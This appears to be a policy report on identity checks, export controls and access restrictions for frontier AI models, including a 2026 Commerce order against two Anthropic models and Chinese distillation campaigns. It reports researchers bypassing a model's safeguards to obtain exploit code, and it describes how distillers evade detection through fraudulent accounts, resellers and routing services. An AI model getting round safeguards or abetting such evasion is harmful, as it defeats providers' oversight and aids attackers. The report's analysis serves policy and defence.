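These limits reduce the need for KYC further down the chain. A client that can only receive a list of security holes in its own software is less dangerous than one that can ask the model anything, so Anthropic can let it benefit from Mythos while knowing less about it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how, in August 2026, the company started letting business customers run Mythos 5 inside a product that scans their code and suggests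 repairs. But a list of holes is also useful to someone who has stolen the code, so the provider still can't ignore the client's identity.

### Records, appeals and exemptions

The companies keep both customers' identity documents and the requests that customers send to the model. A promise to delete one kind of record does not necessarily cover the other.

| | Identity documents | Requests to the model | After a refusal | Main exemptions |
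|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: organisation verification | No contractor named and no retention period given | No special rule | Staff cannot override the result; retries or appeals only where the notice offers them | Existing access continues without verification |
| OpenAI: Daybreak | No retention period given | Approval does not include zero retention | Support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it | Organisations follow different security rules from individuals |
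| Anthropic: identity checks | Persona holds them under Anthropic's rules; no period given | No special rule | Several attempts, then a help form; separate appeal against a ban | July policy covers consumer accounts only |
| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Same identity procedure | Retention required, with a default of 30 days for Mythos | New application after seven days | Some organisations may keep zero retention |

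The failure to state retention periods is a serious omission. Anthropic tells users that it decides how long Persona keeps their passport images, but doesn't say how long that is. The bank rules and Commerce's proposed cloud rule both set fixed periods, which customers could object to but would at least know.

Retaining customers' requests also creates a security risk. A security firm may send the model a client's private code or details of an unfixed security flaw, and a stored copy would be valuable to a hacker. Anthropic requires retention so that people can review warnings from its automatic monitoring. It is developing a system to run this monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, some organisations that already have an exemption from retention can keep it.

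### Evidence on whether the checks work

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published evidence that identity checks reduce misuse. OpenAI's count of verified defenders measures how popular the programme is. The public does not know how many applicants the companies reject, how many of those are dangerous, or how often verified customers break the rules.

Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. That is roughly one appeal for every 29 bans, and about 11 percent of the appeals succeeded. These figures cover every kind of violation, and the identity checks started only in April, so they can't be used to assess the checks.

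If Anthropic had asked for a passport before banning each of the 11.4 million accounts, it would have needed more than 60,000 checks a day. Many of those accounts may have belonged to the same people or to automated programs, which would seldom have completed a check. Even so, the possible volume gives the company a reason to prefer using identity checks only for doubtful cases.

The providers could use data they presumably already have to compare how often verified and unverified customers trigger the same warnings, although verified security workers would trigger more of them because of their jobs. Outsiders could apply with invented companies, as Findley and his colleagues did with shell companies and banks, to test whether the providers read the evidence they collect.

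The public evidence about mistakes is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI has acknowledged that it removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access because of a technical problem in its verification process. It called this "our error" and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. One of them complained on OpenAI's forum that they had used the programme for more than a month, lost access because of the problem and then failed the new check (*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026)). Support staff said they could not change the result.

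It is unclear whether the original fault let unqualified people in or locked qualified people out, and the two would need opposite corrections. OpenAI has not published the number of accounts involved.

### Privacy and anonymity

The June announcement annoyed many Claude users. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* cites an AI summary of a Reddit discussion, which described the community as "overwhelmingly against" the new policy. People who comment on such threads are not a representative sample of users, but their concerns are reasonable.

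A stolen passport scan can help a criminal impersonate its owner, and people cannot replace their faces after a leak. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* explains that facial geometry templates count as biometric data under an Illinois privacy law, and that EU law gives biometric data special protection. Anthropic says that Persona encrypts the data and may use it only for verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic can view the images through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but does not keep copies.

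This protects users if someone breaks into Anthropic, but not if someone breaks into Persona. Using a specialist may well be safer than having every AI company store passports itself, but a contractor that works for many companies is an attractive target. Some users also distrust Persona because Founders Fund, an investment firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. The investment is not evidence that anyone has misused the data.

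BlueDot Impact also raises the concern that a verified account connects a real name to everything its owner has asked. Anthropic promises not to train its models on identity data or share the data for marketing. But it makes an exception for valid legal demands, so a court or government agency could still obtain a user's name.

How much anonymity someone loses depends on how they used the service before. Anyone who pays with a credit card has already given the company a way to trace them. A dissident with a free account and an email address under another name would lose much more, and a promise about advertising would not adequately protect them. The company could protect users better by deleting their identity documents as soon as it had recorded that they passed the check, but then it could not help investigators who later wanted a name.

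That conflict is hard to avoid because investigators have found banks' records most useful after a crime. A company that mainly wanted to stop one person from opening many accounts could keep much less information than one that wanted to help the police.

### People the checks exclude

Some honest people lack an acceptable document. Neither company accepts temporary paper identification or digital driving licences, and OpenAI accepts documents only from countries it supports. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. A user on OpenAI's forum asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder regardless of where they lived (*Organization Verification Policy*). Such a rule would matter to a Russian who had emigrated, because a passport shows the holder's nationality but not whom they work for.

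Other people fail for technical reasons. In May 2026 the software could not match the language of one user's document, and a reply on the forum told them that OpenAI did not allow another attempt (*Requesting Staff Assistance*). An independent developer reported that the system had accepted their documents and selfie but then rejected their identity, which left them unable to use GPT-5 through the API (*Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*). Such posts cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that a final decision without an explanation can leave a user without access to a model.

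OpenAI says that applicants who fail the check keep the access they already had. That is fair when someone wants an optional feature, but less satisfactory for a developer whose product needs the restricted model, especially if competitors have passed. OpenAI now allows retries in some cases, but its staff still can't overrule the system when it makes an obvious mistake.

The company has some reason to keep its decisions secret, because a detailed explanation could teach a criminal how to pass next time. But it could tell an applicant that their document was unreadable without revealing much about its fraud detection. Anthropic is somewhat more flexible, since users who run out of attempts can ask its staff to review their case. In its cybersecurity programme, however, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

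*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) argues that the two companies have become a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm without approval may find fewer vulnerabilities than an approved rival and lose clients as a result. Both AI companies also sell security products, so they may have to decide whether to give a competitor access to their models.

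A customer refused by one bank can try thousands of others, but a security firm that needs the most capable models has only a few suppliers, each with its own conditions. Microsoft's 2023 plan would at least have put decisions about access under a regulator, though a regulator might have taken longer than two days and would not necessarily have approved more applicants. An independent appeal for rejected applicants would be a smaller change, but neither company offers one.

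## Cutting off customers by country or nationality

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves whom to refuse, but a government can also name people, countries or a whole class of foreigners that American companies may not serve. A company can obey such an order only if it can tell which of its customers the order covers.

### Special measures against cloud customers

Commerce's 2024 cloud rule would have let the Secretary of Commerce cut off foreign cloud customers. Section 7.307 called these orders "special measures". The Secretary would first have needed reasonable grounds to conclude that foreigners were using American cloud services for hacking, and could then have acted in one of two ways:

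- **Against a particular person or company:** the Secretary would have had to find a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking, or of supplying them to hackers.
- **Against a whole jurisdiction:** the Secretary would have had to find "any significant number" of foreign persons there doing either of these things.

In both cases the Secretary could have barred American providers from opening or keeping accounts, or set conditions on those accounts. The proposal did not define "significant number", even though a measure against a jurisdiction could have cut off every foreign customer there, including honest ones.

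The Secretary would have had to consult six senior officials, including the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would also have had to consider how much legitimate business the measure would disrupt, what it would cost American providers, and whether the other country had agreed by treaty to help American investigators. The Secretary would have explained the decision in an unclassified document and notified two congressional committees within ten days.

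A determination would have expired after 365 days unless the Secretary published an extension, and providers would have had at least 180 days before they had to act. Without an extension, a ban would therefore have bound them for no more than 185 days. Half a year is a reasonable time for a company to work out which customers it must drop, but a hacker could easily move to another server in that time.

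Commerce seems to have borrowed the design from banking. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury Secretary order special measures against a foreign jurisdiction, bank, type of account or class of transactions "of primary money laundering concern" (FFIEC, *Special measures for jurisdictions, financial institutions, or international transactions*). Commerce's Section 7.307 has a heading with similar wording, "primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern".

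The Treasury has five measures available. The first four make American banks keep extra records or send extra information to the government, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024) that proposed action against an Iraqi bank. Only the fifth lets the Treasury prohibit or restrict the accounts that foreign banks use to access the American financial system. Commerce copied only the fifth, so it would have had no formal way to ask for more information about customers from a suspicious country before restricting them.

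Commerce never used this power because it never finished the rule. The power also covered only hacking, so the Secretary could not have cut off a foreign laboratory merely for training a dangerous model on rented chips.

### Why renting a chip is not an export

Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips, but they may not stop that laboratory from renting computing power, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long treated such rentals as a service rather than an export. BIS explained this in three advisory opinions, which answer questions from particular companies.

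In January 2009 a cloud provider asked whether US export rules applied to its business. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to the Japanese company Timewell, which quotes the opinion. A customer who uses the rented computer to produce controlled data and sends that data abroad is normally the exporter. The law firm Nixon Peabody complained in 2011 that the early opinions covered few situations and left the burden of compliance on the user.

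BIS made an exception for a provider that knows its service will directly help with certain weapons programmes. Commerce later used the same standard of knowledge in its proposed rule on large training runs.

The second opinion, from January 2011, concerned a cloud provider's foreign technical staff. Burns (2013), in a presentation on export controls, summarized the answer as saying that the staff posed no problem because the provider was not an exporter. The third, from November 2014, concerned an online shop whose customers used software in the cloud without downloading it. The shop asked BIS whether the 2009 reasoning also applied to software, and BIS confirmed that letting customers use controlled software only on the provider's servers did not count as exporting it to them, as DeButts explained at the time.

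Suppose a company in Shanghai wants 10,000 restricted chips. An American seller would need a licence to ship them there, but the company can generally rent chips already in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without one. The law firm Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), describes how data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East have built businesses on such rentals.

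The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips in 2026. It calculates that this would increase China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 percent, which implies that China otherwise has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. If those reports are right, the gap is big enough that Commerce should take it seriously.

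### Attempts to close the gap through chip sales

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited the number of advanced chips American companies could export to many countries and controlled exports of some closed models' weights. Fewer chips in third countries would have meant fewer for Chinese companies to rent there.

The rule had little effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025, while IAPS describes it as unenforced. IAPS's description fits better with the Commerce Department's removal of the control on model weights in November 2026, since a rescission in 2025 would have left no control to remove.

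On the day of the May announcement, Commerce also issued guidance warning exporters of chips used to train AI models. They might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if they knew that it would train models for Chinese customers and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance did not cover ordinary commercial rentals. It also depended on what chip sellers knew about their customers' customers, and they would usually know very little.

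The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China went further by making the recipient's own KYC checks a condition of case-by-case review. Commerce can attach this condition because the sale of a chip is plainly an export. But the rule then relies on a Chinese data centre, which American officials cannot easily inspect, to refuse unauthorised remote users. The November 2026 licence rule also works through the chips. Before they arrive, officials review whom the data centre will serve.

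### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give Commerce direct power over rental. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the argument for it during the debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

The House version goes well beyond chips and China. It covers any "foreign person" who remotely uses anything subject to American export law, if the Secretary of Commerce decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. One of its cosponsors, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill applied specifically to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text in the Congressional Record (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) contains no such limit.

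The bill does not mention KYC, but its definition of remote access includes access on a "negligent" basis. A cloud company that made no reasonable effort to identify its customers could therefore face a civil penalty. The bill would probably push providers toward identity checks, with Commerce deciding the details later.

The Senate version is narrower, covering only infrastructure as a service (IaaS) and only customers from four countries, with Hong Kong and Macau included. The House text appears to cover finished software used over the internet, which would include AI models. IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow, because a Chinese company could train its model on a managed platform instead of renting chips directly. But it warns that a very broad version could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software.

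| | Whom the government could bar | From what | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7.307 | Foreigners linked to hacking, or foreign customers in a named jurisdiction | American cloud accounts | Proposed in 2024, never final |
| Remote Access Security Act, House version | Any foreign person | Remote use of anything under export law, if it poses a serious risk | Passed the House |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate version | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Rented infrastructure that gives access to items on the export control list | Not passed by the end of July 2026 |
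| Commerce's letter of 12 June 2026 | All foreign nationals, including those in the United States | Two Anthropic models | Withdrawn after 18 days |

An earlier version of the Act stalled in the Senate in 2024. As of 30 July 2026, the current version was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

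In June 2026, two members of the House proposed a less restrictive approach, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries, as IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would preserve some of the information that Egan and Heim feared losing under a ban, though a company may be reluctant to report a customer it earns money from.

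### The order of 12 June 2026

Two weeks before the Cloud Security Act appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls against remote access without waiting for Congress. The controls applied to two AI models, not chips.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

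On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce can use such a letter to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

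Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day. Its staff began talks with the government, and over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, allowing Anthropic to offer Mythos again to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable, the model for the general public, remained unavailable.

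Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity to it. The reporting commitment somewhat resembles a bank's duty to file suspicious activity reports, but it came from a private negotiation, and the public does not know what triggers a report.

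### A nationality rule without nationality data

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had shut out Americans because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It had begun checking some customers' identity documents in April, but most users had never shown it a passport.

An internet address shows roughly where someone is, so a company can use it to try to block a country. But it doesn't show nationality, so it can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston, whom the order barred, from an American at the next desk, who was still allowed to use the model. Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, but the letter also covered "sending or taking" the model out of the United States. If using a model remotely counts as sending it abroad, the order might also have barred Americans in other countries.

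Even by checking passports, Anthropic could not always have told who was allowed to use the models, because export law generally does not treat US permanent residents as foreign persons. Someone with an Indian passport and a green card could lawfully use the models, so Anthropic would have needed to see the green card as well.

The number of people to check was also a problem, since Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". At a million people a day, checking the first 100 million would have taken more than three months, and the order lasted 18 days.

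Nationality is harder to check when the customer is a business. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, had employees in Canada. As with OpenAI's first checks on organisations, verifying the company would not have identified the person typing, who might have been a Legion employee or customer. Legion could have checked its own staff, but only if it had been given time and Anthropic had been willing to risk prosecution by relying on Legion's answers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

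A company in this position has a strong incentive to refuse too many people, because it may face criminal charges if it serves one foreigner by mistake, but loses only revenue and goodwill if it refuses an American. Banks that drop whole groups of customers respond to similar incentives, though Anthropic had to drop everyone.

The 26 June exemption worked because it replaced the nationality rule with a list of organisations. Anthropic could check whether an organisation was on the list, and it no longer mattered whether a listed organisation had foreign employees. OpenAI did something similar that day when, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Lists are practical for a model with a hundred corporate users, but they would not have brought back Fable, which Commerce restored only by dropping the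 nationality rule.

A government that wants to restrict customers by nationality has two main choices. It can require companies to collect citizenship documents from all customers in advance, which intrudes on their privacy, or it can give companies time to sort their customers after it issues an order. Section 7.307 would have given cloud companies 180 days. That is far too long in an emergency, so an urgent order based on nationality will probably make a company cut off all its customers unless it already has their citizenship data.

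### The government's reasons

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The concern was serious because Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone could remove Fable's safeguards, that ability would be available to anyone with an account.

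Officials also thought Anthropic had responded badly. A senior official accused it of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's first concerns. People close to Anthropic disputed this, saying that officials had asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that it had never refused to fix a problem.

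The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it had tested, whereas the government published no evidence of its own.

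Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when asked who had assessed the risk. Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because a strong safeguard may still be too weak for a very dangerous model, but they leave the factual basis of the order unclear.

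The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also flags more harmless programming requests. The filter addressed the problem better than the ban on foreigners did, because a bypass works equally well for an American criminal, whom the order did not cover.

### The legal objections

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never used it, according to an expert cited by Reuters. The second lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

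The second power fits the stated danger better than the order does. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. But the law firm found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

A more basic objection is that using a model may not export anything. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. Mayer Brown adds that the three advisory opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick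 sent his letter.

The government's best reply may be distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A foreign laboratory could send Fable a huge number of questions and use the answers to copy some of its abilities, so access might eventually give away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a release. It is hard to see why slowly extracting a model's abilities should count as a release when slowly extracting source code does not.

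Another possibility, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that each answer from the model could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. This would avoid the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers or items.

The Remote Access Security Act also weakens the government's position. Its sponsors argued that existing law did not cover remote access, and the House voted to add the power to control it five months before Lutnick acted as if he already had that power. The vote suggests, though, that many legislators would support such a power in principle. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

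Legion sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court never decided whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could argue again that it is.

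### Private letters and foreign customers

Members of both parties criticised how Commerce had acted. At the July hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to. Section 7.307 was vague, but it would have required consultation, a written explanation and notice to Congress.

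Speed and secrecy have advantages when a dangerous flaw has not been fixed, because a public consultation would draw attention to it. That is a good argument for a short emergency order, but a weaker one for leaving the rules unwritten afterwards. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that AI companies now knew the bureau had tools to restrict their models if they did not follow the voluntary process in President Trump's June executive order, under which developers show new models to the government before release.

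Most of the foreigners who openly used Anthropic's models and lost access under the order in June came from countries on good terms with the United States, because Anthropic had already changed its terms in September 2025 to refuse companies more than half owned by entities from places it did not serve, such as China. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to develop its own AI.

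RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that such episodes could also push countries toward models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese. No government can switch these models off remotely. If a foreign bank moved its security work to one, Washington would lose influence over the bank, and Anthropic would no longer see its requests. An 18-day interruption may not persuade many customers to accept a less capable model. But Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, so foreign customers now have to plan for another interruption that they can't predict or appeal.

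## What identity checks miss: false accounts, resellers and downloadable models

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Three Chinese AI companies used Claude anyway, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

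Anthropic believes the companies were distilling Claude, that is, training their own models on its answers. AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model can save much of the cost of developing the same abilities.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing the same companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts.

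It is also unclear how much the Chinese models gained. CNAS's June 2026 report *Adversarial Distillation* cites an estimate that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in one stage of training its R1 model. A third of the Claude data would be only 8 to 21 times as much, though CNAS concludes that it would exceed DeepSeek's total for that stage "by orders of magnitude".

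The three shares were also very unequal. If the exchanges were all about the same length, MiniMax got more than three-quarters of the total, while DeepSeek got between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than it used for R1. To measure the benefit directly, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that this could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would require data that only the Chinese companies have.

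### How Anthropic found the accounts

CNAS describes four kinds of signal that can reveal distillation:

- identity, such as the name, email address and payment method on an account;
- network, such as the internet address a request comes from and whether it fits the customer's stated location;
- behaviour, such as how many requests a customer sends and whether several accounts act together;
- the content of the requests and the model's answers.

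The identity details on the 24,000 accounts were of little use by themselves because the accounts were fraudulent. The accounts also averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so Anthropic had to notice that they were connected.

The coordination was visible in what the accounts sent and how they behaved. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many honest customers might send something similar, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times, and some shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

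Anthropic relied more on internet addresses and request metadata, the technical information sent with each request, to identify the companies responsible. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, the timing also matched its published product plans. Other AI businesses had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

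Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign was by far the largest of the three. The signals of such a campaign become clearer as it grows, so a company that waits for strong evidence may already have given away much of what it wants to protect.

Stricter identity checks would have made the accounts harder to replace. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, new accounts appeared within hours of Anthropic banning the old ones. If each new account had required a passport and a selfie, the people opening them would have had to find another person willing to pass the check every time. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, whose account programmes fraudsters had exploited most often.

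A passport check identifies the person who opens an account, not everyone who uses it later. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A customer could also pass the check with a real passport and then sell access to the account.

Spreading requests across more accounts also makes each account look less suspicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another campaign, which began in July. At its peak, over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in two days, or about four each. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence.

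### What the intermediaries can see

A customer can use a model without dealing directly with its developer. For example, Amazon, Microsoft and Google run other companies' models on their clouds. If someone uses Claude through Amazon, Amazon receives the request and can see all four kinds of signal, while Anthropic may see few or none.

Amazon promises that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". Honest businesses have good reason to want this, since they may send the model trade secrets. But the promise also makes it harder for Anthropic to notice distillation on Amazon's cloud, and contracts between the companies can leave it unclear who should look for it.

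Cloud companies have some reason to protect the developers they work with, but they earn money from heavy use. They do not depend on any one model staying ahead, and they also sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. A cloud company might therefore lose less from distillation than the developer whose model is copied.

Routing services such as OpenRouter connect customers to models from many providers. They save developers from connecting to each provider separately, and can send each request to the model with the best price or performance. A routing service can identify the account that sent a request, but it can pass the request on under its own credentials and internet address. The model provider then sees the routing service as its customer.

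Suppose a company sends three million requests through a routing service that splits them equally among three model providers. Each provider sees only a million requests, mixed with those of other customers. Only the routing service can see that all three million came from one company. It has no duty to tell anyone, and it earns more when customers send more requests. CNAS notes that OpenRouter lets customers limit themselves to models whose developers allow distillation, but this is optional.

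Customers can also run free routing software on their own computers. Then there is no separate business to ask for records, and banning one copy would not stop people from using another.

Unauthorised resellers, known in China as transfer stations, sell access to models that their customers cannot buy directly. Most advertise this openly. The biggest reseller of Claude access that CNAS found had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Many buyers probably just want help with programming or translation, but their requests help to hide distillation because the model provider sees ordinary requests and distillation requests coming from the same accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

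A reseller that forwards requests may see everything its customers ask, while one that only sells login details may know very little. The model provider sees a purchased identity and a misleading location. The reseller has no reason to correct either, because its business depends on hiding its customers. One reseller lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses.

None of these intermediaries can hide a request from the company running the model, because the model has to process it to answer. The content of requests is therefore the most dependable of the four signals, but also the most intrusive to monitor.

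### Models that anyone can download

Someone who cannot get an account with the provider of a closed model may be able to download an open-weight one. In spring 2026, the UK government estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind the most advanced American ones, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

Downloadable models limit what any access rule can achieve. Suppose a company restricts a new hacking ability to verified customers in January. If a downloadable model has the same ability by September, the restriction has delayed unverified criminals by eight months. That could be very useful if defenders spend those months finding and fixing security holes. After that, the identity check protects the public only from newer abilities that downloadable models do not yet have.

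The UK government also estimated that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months. A lag of eight months is two doublings, so by that measure open-weight models would be about a quarter as capable as the most advanced ones. A criminal who wants the best model still needs an account.

The delay may be shorter in cybersecurity. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. It cites an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release. This is one developer's comparison of two models in one field, so it does not contradict the broader eight-month estimate.

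Safeguards on open-weight models are also weak, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. It also cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An identity check at an American AI company could not have stopped that attacker.

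Once people have copied a model, modified it and built it into other products, nobody can reliably trace or recall it. A compute provider could check customers who rent chips to run the model. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so Egan and Heim's proposed threshold would miss nearly all of these customers.

If a Chinese company uses distillation to copy an ability from Claude and then publishes the weights of its own model, other developers can distil that model freely. Preventing distillation could therefore lengthen the delay that access rules provide, though nobody knows by how much, because Chinese developers also do their own research.

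### Making the answers harder to copy

Anthropic and OpenAI have reported their largest improvements from defences that do not depend on the customer's identity. They protect the model's reasoning, the notes it writes while working towards an answer, which are especially useful for training other models. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of this reasoning.

*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether hiding a model's reasoning helps prevent copying. OpenAI trained two copies of a model, one on full reasoning and the other on summaries. On a test of exploiting software flaws, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0 percent and the other scored 26.2 percent. But when OpenAI gave the models much less room to reason during the test, the copy trained on summaries did better, by 18.0 percent to 13.6, so summaries are still worth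 copying.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports that in the company's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier answers succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent.

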